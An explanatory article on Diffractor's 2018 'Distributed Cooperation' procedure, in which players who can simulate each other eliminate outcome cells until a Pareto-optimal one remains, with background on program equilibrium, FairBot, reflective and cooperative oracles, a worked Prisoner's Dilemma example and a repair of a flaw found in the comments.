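# "Distributed Cooperation": Diffractor's 2018 procedure for reaching Pareto-optimal outcomes in games

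## Cooperation between programs that can predict each other, 2004 to 2017

In 2018 a researcher who writes as Diffractor published *Distributed Cooperation*, a short mathematical post on game theory. It describes a procedure in which players who can see one another's strategies rule out outcomes, round by round, until one remains. Diffractor proves that this last outcome is Pareto-optimal among those considered, meaning that none of the others would make one player better off without making another worse off. The post does not use logical inductors (algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements), though people sometimes describe it as a result about them. Diffractor covered logical inductors in a separate post, *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, and got a different result.

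The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley listed "Distributed Cooperation" among new research write-ups in its *April 2018 Newsletter* (2018). MIRI had by then spent several years on the question behind the post, which is what happens in a game when the players are programs that can predict each other. Much of that work starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

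Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's move first. Players may randomize, so let p be the probability that player 1 cooperates and q the probability that player 2 does. Their expected payoffs are

U1 = 2q − p and U2 = 2p − q.

Cooperating costs a player one unit and gives the other player two. With no randomizing, the payoffs (player 1's first) are:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
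|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 does best by setting p to 0 whatever q is, because raising p lowers U1. Defection is therefore the dominant strategy for player 1, and likewise for player 2. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. The only one in this game is for both players to defect, which gives each of them 0.

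The Pareto-optimal outcomes are those where at least one player is certain to cooperate. If both players might defect, raising p and q by the same small amount raises both payoffs by that amount. Mutual defection, for example, is not Pareto-optimal, because mutual cooperation would give both players 1. A Pareto-optimal outcome can still be unfair, as when p = 1 and q = 0, which gives player 1 a payoff of −1 and player 2 a payoff of 2.

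### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. A computer runs all the programs, and each can read the text of the others before it picks a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, in which no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". The two copies cooperate, and each player gets 1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither player gains by switching.

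The same trick works in many other games. Each program plays its part in a chosen joint strategy as long as all the texts match. If player i's text differs, the other programs switch to the strategies that hold player i's payoff down the most. The lowest payoff they can hold player i to is player i's threat point. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any joint strategy that gives each player at least their threat point.

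In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 0, so mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and p = 1, q = 1/2 all qualify. The last of these gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and player 2 a payoff of 1.5. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it over the alternatives.

The test for identity also has a more practical problem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one of the two copies makes them defect against each other. A C++ version and a Python version would also defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of approved opponents, but would then have to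 do all the reasoning in advance.

A program could predict its opponent by running the opponent's code, but the opponent may do the same, and then each simulation starts another and neither finishes. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle. They still study programs that run their opponents, because such programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that act the same.

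### Cooperation by proof

One can sometimes prove what a program will do without running it. Barasz and colleagues used this fact to design a family of programs. Games between these programs are called modal combat, after the modal logic of provability used to work out which programs cooperate with each other. The simplest interesting program in the family is FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

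Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. Most people guess that both defect, since each needs a proof of the other's cooperation and neither has a rule for making the first move. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom got it wrong at first, as did Critch.

The reason is Löb's theorem. If a formal system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic proves the conditional "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it also proves φ. This is surprising at first, because it means that the system can prove such a conditional only for statements that it proves anyway.

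Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1", and write □A for "Peano arithmetic proves A". The argument then runs:

1. From the two source codes, □A implies B and □B implies A. Peano arithmetic can verify both implications.
2. So □A and □B together imply A and B together.
3. A proof of the joint statement "A and B" yields a proof of each half. So □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
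4. Chaining these gives: □(A and B) implies (A and B). Peano arithmetic proves this conditional.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

Both proofs exist, so both FairBots cooperate. This outcome depends on which action requires a proof. If both programs instead defected only when they found a proof that the other defects, and cooperated otherwise, the same five steps would lead to mutual defection.

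The argument uses only the fact that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots written in different programming languages therefore cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues show that they do so even if they search for proofs from different axioms. A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain number of characters still cooperates with its copy, as long as that limit is large enough. If the limit is too small, the FairBot finds no proof and defects.

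FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 1 when it could have gotten 2 by defecting. PrudentBot fixes this with a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, but FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass, so PrudentBot cooperates with both. The second test requires a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This is because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that the axioms do not prove falsehoods.

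Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing it as a virtue to cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. They give the example of a cold virus, which someone determined enough could model as a CooperateBot because it "chooses" not to make its host sicker. People don't feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends.

"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" acknowledges that real agents do not exchange source code with perfect reliability, and it identifies no satisfactory sense in which PrudentBot is the best program to submit. Its list of open problems matters more for later work. In a game with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot replace the question of whether to cooperate with the question of which cooperative outcome to settle on, and the proof-based approach does not help answer it. The programs also never randomize, and the theory had little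 to offer for games with three or more players.

### Reflective oracles

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) assumed that every player can already predict every other player and asked whether that assumption is consistent.

Two deterministic programs cannot always predict each other accurately. In Matching Pennies, each player picks heads or tails; player 1 wins if the picks match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If player 2 foresees that player 1 will pick heads, player 2 picks tails. But player 1 would have foreseen that and picked tails too. Every pair of definite picks has this problem, because the losing player would have switched after predicting the other's pick.

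A reflective oracle is an idealized device that avoids this problem by answering some questions at random. A program queries it with a pair (M, t), where M is a program that outputs 0 or 1 and t is a number between 0 and 1. The query is whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than t. M may itself query the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above t and no if it is below t. If the probability is exactly t, the oracle may answer yes or no, with any probabilities.

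This freedom to randomize is enough to prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to randomize. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can meet these requirements for every program that is certain to halt with an output of 0 or 1.

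A player can use the oracle to choose a best response. Suppose the player has two actions, 0 and 1, with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write u(0) and u(1) for the expected utility of each action, given what the other players do. The player writes a helper program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2,

which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. Then the player asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2 and acts on the answer. The helper program can refer to the other players' programs, which refer to their own helpers and so on in a circle, without any infinite loop, because the oracle supplies the answers directly.

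If every player does this, each one plays a best response to what the others actually do, so together they play a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues also proved the converse, that every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle that produces it. In Matching Pennies, each player plays heads half the time.

The outcome is worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 3 brings the payoffs into range. Cooperating then yields 1/3 less than defecting whatever the other player does, so the helper program outputs 1 (for "cooperate") with probability 1/3, the oracle answers no, and both players defect. They defect despite predicting each other perfectly because each still uses its prediction to choose a best response.

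Two other facts about these oracles matter for the 2018 post. First, many oracles satisfy the definition, with at least one for each equilibrium. Second, an ordinary calculation can find suitable answers to a finite, self-contained set of questions. Fallenstein and colleagues do this by constructing a game, with extra players added, whose Nash equilibria encode the answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies these oracles to players who do not know which game they are in. It gives strategies that converge to approximate Nash equilibria and that a computer can approximate ever more closely.

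### Cooperative oracles

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant 2017), joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, introduced the idea of choosing a good reflective oracle when there are many. Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does. Any shared probability is then self-consistent, from certain defection to certain cooperation, and each has an oracle that reports it correctly. A cooperative oracle is the one that gives mutual cooperation. For a self-contained game with finitely many players, the definition requires a Pareto-optimal point among the self-consistent ones. The full definition also has to account for outside spectators who care how the game ends.

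Specifying which points are consistent requires a broader description of the players than "chooses a best response". A joint strategy r consists of one probability distribution over moves for each player. A Kakutani strategy for player i is a rule that assigns to every r a non-empty, convex set of responses that player i would accept. Convexity means that any mixture of two acceptable responses is also acceptable. The rule must also have a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of joint strategies converges to r, and acceptable responses to them converge to x, then x is an acceptable response to r.

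Best response is such a rule. In Matching Pennies, a player's best response jumps from heads to tails as the opponent's probability of heads crosses 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every mixture of heads and tails is a best response, and these mixtures connect the two pure choices.

If all the players use Kakutani strategies, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, a joint strategy in which each player's part is among the responses that player accepts. The fixed points are the Nash equilibria when everyone uses best response, but other rules give other fixed points.

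Garrabrant described the same thing in terms of fairness. Player i's fair set consists of the joint strategies in which player i's part is an acceptable response to the whole. Garrabrant interprets these as the outcomes in which player i does not feel exploited, though player i may be content to exploit others. The intersection of all the fair sets is the set of fixed points, so Kakutani's theorem shows it is never empty. One then picks a Pareto-optimal point from this intersection.

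Such a point always exists. The intersection is closed and bounded and the utilities are continuous, so U1 reaches a maximum on it. Among the points where U1 is at its maximum, we can select those that maximize U2, and continue in this way through the remaining players. No point of the intersection is a Pareto improvement on the points that remain, because it would have had a higher utility at one of the stages. This selection favours player 1, but it serves only to prove existence. Where several points are Pareto-optimal, the definition allows any of them.

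Garrabrant's first example uses the payoffs given above, and each player rejects as exploitative any outcome that gives the other more. Player 1 therefore accepts an outcome when U1 ≥ U2, or 2q − p ≥ 2p − q. This simplifies to p ≤ q, so player 1 never agrees to cooperate with higher probability than player 2. The response rule "cooperate with probability min(p, q)" has exactly this fair set, and it is continuous, so it is a Kakutani strategy. Player 2 uses the mirror image, with fair set q ≤ p.

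The fair sets overlap where p = q. On that line both players get 2p − p = p, so the only Pareto-optimal point is p = q = 1, where both players are certain to cooperate.

This outcome depended in large part on the players' own rules. If both players used best response instead, the only consistent point would be mutual defection, and the cooperative oracle would have to select it because it can only choose among existing fixed points. If only player 2 used best response, q would be 0, and player 1's rule against cooperating more than player 2 would force p to 0 as well. Player 1 would gain nothing but would avoid a payoff of −1.

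In a second example, each player thinks it fair to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each accepts less than 1.1 only if the other's payoff also falls below 0.8, by at least 0.1 for every unit of shortfall. Player 1's fair set becomes p ≤ (40q + 23)/70, player 2's is the mirror image, and the best consistent point is p = q = 23/30. Both get about 0.77, compared with 1 for the more modest players in the first example. The scheme is attractive because players with incompatible demands still do much better than they would under mutual defection. Garrabrant took the underlying idea from a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky on cooperating with agents who have different notions of fairness.

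Pareto-optimality does not always single out one outcome. If player 2 always cooperates and player 1 keeps the rule p ≤ q, every value of p is consistent and every resulting outcome is Pareto-optimal, from payoffs of 2 and −1 at p = 0 to 1 and 1 at p = 1, so a further criterion is needed to choose among them. Garrabrant also left open how a player should decide what counts as fair.

Another gap was that the existence proof finds its Pareto-optimal point by maximizing over the whole set of consistent outcomes, which no player in the game can do. Anyone who can compute Nash equilibria can approximate an ordinary reflective oracle, but Garrabrant's series of posts contained no comparable procedure for cooperative oracles. Garrabrant stopped the series because a co-author was trying to turn it into a formal paper. *Distributed Cooperation* opens with the question of whether players could reach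 a Pareto-optimal consistent point by a procedure of their own.

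## The 2018 procedure and its proof

*Distributed Cooperation* is dated 18 March 2018 on the forum LessWrong. Diffractor claimed little credit for the result, which had been "floating around MIRI for a while", and thought that "Scott, Sam, and Abram" (presumably Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Abram Demski) had worked on it, perhaps with others. Diffractor formalized the idea and extended it from two players with two moves each to any finite number of players and moves. A commenter who already knew the idea said that part of the original motivation was to bring cooperative oracles closer to the proof-based cooperation of programs like FairBot.

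A game with randomized strategies has infinitely many outcomes, too many to rule out one at a time, so Diffractor first groups them into finitely many cells.

### Cells

If a player has two moves, a strategy is a number between 0 and 1, the probability of the first move, so the possible strategies form a line segment. With three moves they form a triangle, and with four a tetrahedron. Diffractor picks a large whole number x, sets ε = 1/x, and slices each shape wherever the probability of some move is a multiple of ε. This cuts the segment into x short segments, the triangle into x² small triangles, and the tetrahedron into small tetrahedra and octahedra.

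A cell of the whole game combines one piece for each player. If player 1 has three moves and player 2 has two, the cells are small triangular prisms that together fill a large one. The indices (c1, ..., cn) identify each cell, where ci is the piece that contains player i's strategy.

Cells include their boundaries, so a joint strategy on the boundary between two cells belongs to both. This determines which removals are possible in the example below.

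### Ruling out a cell

Each player uses a Kakutani strategy, the kind of response rule that cooperative oracles also require. Player i rules out a cell if it contains no joint strategy r in which player i's own part is an acceptable response to r, because player i will do something else whichever point of the cell the others try to play. Such a cell lies entirely outside what Garrabrant calls player i's fair set.

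Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that the players' strategies always have at least one joint fixed point. No player can rule out a cell that contains one, so at least one cell always remains. When only one cell remains, it contains every joint fixed point.

The theorem also limits each player separately. If the other players' strategies are held fixed, player i's rule becomes a Kakutani rule on player i's own strategies, so it must have a fixed point. Whatever the others do, then, the rule must accept at least one of player i's strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cannot refuse every outcome in which the opponent defects, because the player still has to do something if the opponent defects.

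### Rankings and rounds

Each player ranks the cells by their own utility at the cell's midpoint. Utility varies a little within a cell, but Diffractor reasons that the midpoint is a good approximation when ε is small. (A commenter later found a flaw in relying on midpoints.)

If cell D is a Pareto improvement on cell C, every player must also rank D above C, including players who get the same utility from both. One way to ensure this is to break ties by the sum of all the players' utilities, since a Pareto improvement always raises the sum.

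At the start of each round, a random number generator divides the cells already ruled out among the players. Each player is responsible for the cells in their share and may switch to any new strategy that meets three conditions:

1. It is a Kakutani strategy.
2. It rules out every cell in the player's share.
3. Among the cells still remaining, it rules out only those at the bottom of the player's ranking, with no gaps.

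Suppose the remaining cells are A, B and C, and a player ranks A lowest and C highest. The player may remove nothing, only A, or both A and B, but may not remove B and keep A.

If some player cannot meet the conditions, or if nobody can remove another cell, the generator draws a new division and the players try again. The procedure ends when one cell remains. The first round has no ruled-out cells to divide, so every share is empty. The conditions allow a player to remove nothing, but in Diffractor's informal description, the players remove the outcomes they most dislike whenever they can.

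Redividing the cells matters because of the limit on what each player can rule out. A player who had to keep ruling out every cell they had ever removed would soon be unable to remove more. If another player takes over some of those cells, the first player can remove new ones.

Diffractor argues that the procedure requires less goodwill from the players than it seems to. They can simulate one another's strategies, so everyone knows which cells have been removed. Taking responsibility for someone else's removals is a small demand, because if the game ended at that point, nobody could have played those cells anyway. The condition on ties is harder to justify. Diffractor concedes that a purely self-interested player has no reason to favour a cell that is better only for others, though the player has no reason to object to it either.

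### Why the last cell is Pareto-optimal

Suppose that C is the last cell and that some other cell D is a Pareto improvement on it. Some player must have removed D in an earlier round, when C was still available. That player ranked C below D, because every player ranks a Pareto improvement higher. The third condition lets a player remove a cell only together with every remaining cell ranked below it, so the player would have had to remove C as well. But C survived, so no such D exists.

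This shows that C is Pareto-optimal when one compares the cells by their midpoints. The argument uses only the rankings and the ban on gaps, and nothing about the game itself. But the argument would be of little use if the procedure could stall with several cells left.

### Why the procedure cannot get stuck

Diffractor proves that whenever at least two cells remain, some division of the ruled-out cells lets a player remove another cell. The proof uses a backup cell b, a remaining cell that all the players steer towards.

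Every cell except b belongs to exactly one player's domain. A cell is in player i's domain if i is the last index at which it differs from b. Player n's domain therefore contains every cell that differs from b in player n's piece. Player n − 1's domain contains the cells that match b in player n's piece but differ in player n − 1's, and so on down to player 1.

Diffractor illustrates this with a cube of coloured blocks from the video game Minecraft. Suppose each of three players has two moves and ten pieces, which makes a cube of 1,000 cells. Player 3's domain is the 900 cells outside the flat layer that contains the backup cell. Player 2's domain is the 90 cells in that layer that are outside the backup cell's column. Player 1's domain is the other 9 cells in that column.

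Now give each player responsibility for the ruled-out cells in their own domain. A player can rule out any chosen list of cells from that domain, and no others, by steering towards the backup cell whenever the joint strategy is in or very near a listed cell. To write this as a formula, let r be the joint strategy, ri player i's part of it, and mi the midpoint of player i's piece of the backup cell. Let d be the distance from r to the nearest listed cell, and let δ be a small positive number. Player i responds with

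(1 − t)·ri + t·mi, where t = max(0, 1 − d/δ).

This gives a single response that varies continuously with r, so it is a Kakutani strategy. Inside a listed cell, d is 0 and t is 1, so player i responds with mi. Every cell in player i's domain has a different piece for player i than the backup cell does. Since mi lies in the interior of the backup piece, it cannot equal ri, so the listed cell contains no acceptable point.

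Cells not on the list stay available. If δ is small enough, each of them has interior points more than δ away from every listed cell. At those points, t is 0 and player i responds with ri, which leaves them unchanged.

So whichever remaining cell is the backup, the players can jointly keep every ruled-out cell ruled out. The proof must also show that some player can remove a new cell. The third condition requires the new cell to be that player's lowest-ranked remaining cell, and the steering rule requires it to be in that player's domain.

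Start with player n, and let w be the remaining cell that player n ranks lowest. If some other remaining cell differs from w in player n's piece, make that cell the backup. Then w is in player n's domain, so player n can add w to the list and remove it from the remaining cells.

If there is no such cell, all the remaining cells have the same piece for player n. We then move to player n − 1 and take the remaining cell that this player ranks lowest. If another remaining cell has a different piece for player n − 1, that cell becomes the backup. The two cells have the same piece for player n, so the lowest-ranked cell is in player n − 1's domain, and player n − 1 can remove it.

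Otherwise, we continue down to player 1. If nobody can remove anything, the remaining cells match in every player's piece, so they are all the same cell. That contradicts the assumption that at least two remain.

As long as the random generator gives every division some chance, a suitable one eventually comes up. There are finitely many cells, so the procedure ends with probability 1, but it could take a very long time. With two players and ten pieces each, when two cells remain, the 98 ruled-out cells can be divided in 2^98 (about 3 × 10^29) ways, and the proof guarantees only that at least one of these works. Players who know one another's rankings would not have to wait, because they could use the proof to construct a division that works.

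### A Prisoner's Dilemma with four cells

*Distributed Cooperation* does not work through a particular game, so here is a small illustration using the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier, U1 = 2q − p and U2 = 2p − q. Cut each player's probability of cooperating into just two pieces, low (0 to 1/2) and high (1/2 to 1), with midpoints 1/4 and 3/4. The payoffs at the four midpoints, with player 1's first, are:

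| | Player 2 low | Player 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 low** | 1/4, 1/4 | 5/4, −1/4 |
| **Player 1 high** | −1/4, 5/4 | 3/4, 3/4 |

The four cells are low-low, low-high, high-low and high-high, with player 1's piece listed first. Player 1 ranks them, from worst to best, as high-low, low-low, high-high, low-high. Player 2 ranks them, also from worst to best, as low-high, low-low, high-high, high-low. Each player's worst cell is the one where the other player exploits them.

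In round one, player 1 removes high-low. Player 1 would also like to remove low-low, the next worst. But the two cells cover every value of p when q is low, so removing both would leave player 1 with no acceptable response to a low q. Player 2 removes low-high and must stop there for the same reason.

Low-low and high-high remain, and both players rank low-low lower. To make progress, someone must remove low-low while the two players between them keep the other two cells ruled out. There are four ways to divide those two cells:

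| Responsible for low-high | Responsible for high-low | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Player 2 | Both can remove low-low |
| Player 2 | Player 1 | Neither can remove low-low |
| Player 1 | Player 1 | Player 1 cannot rule out both |
| Player 2 | Player 2 | Player 2 cannot rule out both |

Suppose each player keeps the cell they removed in round one, so that player 1 has high-low and player 2 has low-high. Neither can then remove low-low, for the same reason as in round one.

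Player 1 cannot be responsible for ruling out both cells, because both include the boundary q = 1/2. On that boundary, high-low contains every p from 1/2 to 1, and low-high contains every p from 0 to 1/2. Player 1 would therefore have to reject every possible response to q = 1/2, which no Kakutani strategy can do. Player 2 cannot be responsible for both cells either, for the same reason at p = 1/2.

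The players can make progress only if each takes responsibility for ruling out the cell in which they would exploit the other. Player 1 then has to rule out low-high and also wants to rule out low-low. Together, these cells cover all the outcomes where p is low, so player 1 can rule out both by cooperating with probability 3/4 whatever player 2 does. This strategy allows some points in high-low, but player 2 is now responsible for ruling out that cell. Player 2 likewise cooperates with probability 3/4 whatever player 1 does. This leaves high-high, with a payoff of 3/4 for each player.

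The backup-cell proof gives the same division. Player 2 is the last player and ranks low-low lowest. High-high differs from low-low in player 2's piece, so high-high becomes the backup. High-low and low-low then fall in player 2's domain, and low-high falls in player 1's. If all four divisions are equally likely, it takes four draws on average to get this one.

Under this division, player 1 depends on player 2 for protection against exploitation. Player 1 no longer lowers p when q is low, so player 1 would lose if player 2 could drop the responsibility for high-low and cooperate less. Diffractor's point that the responsibilities impose little on the players therefore assumes that everyone sticks to the strategies they have shown.

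The outcome also depends on both players removing their worst cell promptly. Suppose player 2 removes nothing in round one, so only high-low is removed, and the next draw makes player 2 responsible for it. Player 2 now cannot remove low-high, because that would require ruling out both cells at p = 1/2. Player 1 has no responsibilities and removes low-low. From then on, player 2 cannot remove low-high under any division, and player 1 eventually removes high-high. The last cell is low-high, where player 1 gets 5/4 and player 2 gets −1/4. It is also Pareto-optimal, since each of the other three cells would leave player 1 worse off.

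A finer grid has more such cells. With ten pieces per player, 19 of the 100 midpoints are Pareto-optimal, namely those where at least one player cooperates with probability 0.95. The proof guarantees that the procedure ends at one of these 19 but does not determine which. Both players get 0.95 at one of them, while at the most lopsided, one player gets 1.85 and the other gets −0.85.

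## The flaw found in the comments, its repair and the comparison with program equilibrium

Diffractor proved that the last cell is Pareto-optimal when one compares cells by their midpoints, but the players care about the whole game. In the comments on *Distributed Cooperation*, the reader who already knew the idea pointed out that this difference can cause large losses.

### What midpoints can hide

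The commenter granted that midpoints are a good approximation when cells are small, and imagined a grid fine enough for an accuracy of 0.001. The procedure might still end at a midpoint worth 2, 2 and 3 to three players when another cell has a midpoint worth 100, 100 and 2.9999999. The second midpoint is not a Pareto improvement on the first, because player 3 would lose a ten-millionth of a unit, so player 3 may have removed it. But the second cell also contains a point worth 100, 100 and 3, which would give players 1 and 2 another 98 each without making player 3 worse off.

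A finer grid makes the approximation more accurate, but any error above zero is enough to cause the problem, so no grid is fine enough to rule it out in every game.

### A weaker guarantee

Diffractor accepted the objection and proposed aiming for weak Pareto-optimality, meaning that no alternative makes every player better off. The players could then drop the awkward rule about breaking ties in favour of others. The commenter had disliked that rule too, and doubted that it would follow from any general theory of decision-making.

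In a two-player game, the two standards differ only where one player can gain while the other's payoff stays the same. Diffractor's illustration shows the possible payoffs as a quadrilateral, with one player's payoff on each axis. If a flat top edge meets a vertical right edge, every point on both edges is weakly Pareto-optimal, but only the corner is Pareto-optimal. If the corner is obtuse, every point on both edges meets both standards. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here has an obtuse corner at (1, 1), with edges running to (−1, 2) and (2, −1), so the change of standard makes no difference to it.

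Diffractor also allowed a small margin d. The new goal was an outcome that no alternative beats by more than d for every player at once. The thread ends with Diffractor promising to work on a proof, but the proof needs only a short argument.

Choose a grid fine enough that each player's utility at any point in a cell is within d/2 of their utility at the cell's midpoint. Let C be the last cell and D any other cell.

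1. Some player i removed D while C was still available. The ban on gaps means that player i did not rank C below D, so D's midpoint is worth no more to player i than C's.
2. Any point in D is worth at most d/2 more to player i than D's midpoint.
3. The point that the players actually choose in C is worth at most d/2 less to player i than C's midpoint.
4. So no point in D beats the chosen point by more than d for player i, and therefore none does so for everyone.

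Two points within C also differ by at most d, which covers the remaining case. A suitable grid always exists because the utilities are continuous. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with pieces of length ε, a payoff differs from its midpoint value by at most 1.5ε, so d is 3ε. A margin of 0.01 therefore requires 300 pieces per player.

The repair makes the guarantee true, but it does not help players 1 and 2 in the commenter's example. The outcome worth 2, 2 and 3 is weakly Pareto-optimal because moving to 100, 100 and 3 does not benefit player 3. Diffractor argued that a little noise in the payoffs usually removes exact ties. That makes little difference here, because the guarantee would still allow the bad outcome if player 3 gained less than d from the move.

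### How little a player can get

Neither version of Pareto-optimality sets a minimum payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player 0, the worst payoff was −1/4 with four cells and −0.85 with ten pieces per player. It approaches −1 as the grid gets finer.

Players can avoid this if they act in the first round, when nobody has any responsibilities. Player 2 can list every cell whose midpoint is worth less than 0 to player 2, and steer towards certain defection whenever the joint strategy is in or very near a listed cell. Player 2 cooperates with positive probability everywhere in those cells, so steering this way rules them all out. The listed cells are the lowest in player 2's ranking, as the rules require, and removed cells never come back. If both players do this on the ten-piece grid, only 9 of the 19 Pareto-optimal cells can be the last one left. In the most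 lopsided of the nine, one player gets 1.35 and the other 0.15.

The same move works in other games if the player steers towards a best response. A best response always yields at least the threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player, so steering towards one rules out any cell where every point is worth less than that to the player. A player who acts promptly can thus secure roughly their threat point, but the rules do not ensure that anyone acts promptly, and responsibilities can interfere later.

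That still leaves a wide range between 0.15 and 1.35. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that agents may all agree to reach some Pareto-optimal outcome and still insist on different ones. In the 2018 procedure, the order of removals and the random draws determine which one is reached, and neither is related to fairness.

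### Whether selfish players would follow the rules

Demski (2023), in *Contra Common Knowledge*, applies the same kind of elimination to a dinner appointment. Alice and Bob want to meet at whichever of two restaurants a certain chef is working in. Alice knows which one and sends Bob a message. Each gets 1 if they meet there, 0 for staying home and −2 for going out otherwise. The app confirms each message automatically, then confirms the confirmation, and so on, but any transmission may fail. If the chance of failure is 1%, three of the possible plans have these expected payoffs:

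| Plan | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice always goes; Bob goes if the message arrives | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Alice goes only if a confirmation arrives; Bob goes if the message arrives | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Alice goes only if a confirmation arrives; Bob goes only if the next one arrives | 0.95 | 0.97 |

(Some of Demski's own figures would come out about 0.01 higher because of a slip, which does not change the conclusion.)

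Under the first plan, Alice gains by waiting for a confirmation. Bob then gains by waiting for one too, which leaves both worse off than under the first plan. If each keeps asking for one more confirmation than the other, they never meet. Players who eliminate outcomes together would eliminate the third plan because the first is better for both. But the first plan is not an equilibrium, since Alice would still do better by departing from it. Demski calls the reasoning behind cooperative oracles mostly selfish, but says it is not a robust equilibrium because rational agents can often gain an advantage by doing something else.

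### The price of greed

Garrabrant's fair sets, the outcomes each player accepts as not exploitative, deal with greed differently. When each player insisted on cooperating only 90% of the time, the two ended up cooperating with probability 23/30. Under the same penalty rule, that probability would fall to 16/30 if each insisted on 80%, and to 9/30 at 70%. Each player's payoff equals this probability, so each further 10-point reduction lowers both payoffs by 7/30.

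The penalty must be designed carefully. Diffractor later considered a game in which one player copies the other's probability of cooperating, and the other cooperates with a slightly lower probability than the first. Any gap, however small, makes mutual defection the only consistent outcome.

The elimination procedure has no such penalty. Two greedy players still finish near the edge where at least one of them is certain to cooperate, so they waste almost nothing. But the procedure also doesn't penalize a player who gets the better side of a lopsided result.

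### Spectators

Requiring Pareto-optimality can fail to rule out any outcome if it counts players who have no moves. Suppose a jailer has no moves but loses whatever the two prisoners gain. Every outcome is then Pareto-optimal, including mutual defection, because any improvement for the prisoners hurts the jailer.

Garrabrant solved this with stratified Pareto-optimality. Each player lists the others whose choices affect them, and the method first settles the groups that depend on nobody outside the group. The prisoners depend only on each other, so they get a Pareto-optimal outcome of their own. The method then treats their moves as fixed and turns to the players who depend on them.

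An infinite chain of players breaks the method. Suppose there is one player for every integer, and each wants to output 1 with the highest possible probability. The rules force each player's probability to be half the previous player's, unless the previous player's is 0, when any value is allowed. If some player is the first with a positive probability, an earlier one could go from 0 to 1 without affecting anyone it depends on. If all are at 0, any of them could do the same. No outcome is therefore optimal for everyone, so Garrabrant had to accept limits of optimal outcomes as well. In this case, the limit is that everyone outputs 1 with probability 0.

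A commenter found a more practical weakness. If the jailer must give a bonus of 10^−10 to one prisoner or the other, the prisoners depend on the jailer, so every outcome in which they cooperate equally often counts as optimal again. Garrabrant agreed but had no solution. Another commenter suggested measuring dependence by how much one player can change another's payoff, instead of treating it as all or nothing.

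The 2018 procedure needs no extra definition to exclude a pure spectator, at least once the tie-breaking rule is removed. A player with no moves cannot rule out a cell, so the proof needs only the rankings of players who can. But a jailer who can hand out a tiny bonus does have moves, and could use them to rule out cells that the prisoners want.

### From strategies to oracles

When someone later asked about the planned paper on cooperative oracles, Garrabrant did not intend to return to the subject and pointed to Diffractor, who had been thinking and writing about it. Diffractor's later write-up applied the theory to the oracles themselves instead of to joint strategies. Its main theorem is that some reflective oracle is optimal, in the stratified sense or as a limit, for every player at once. For any finite group whose chain of dependence ends, the oracle is optimal without taking limits.

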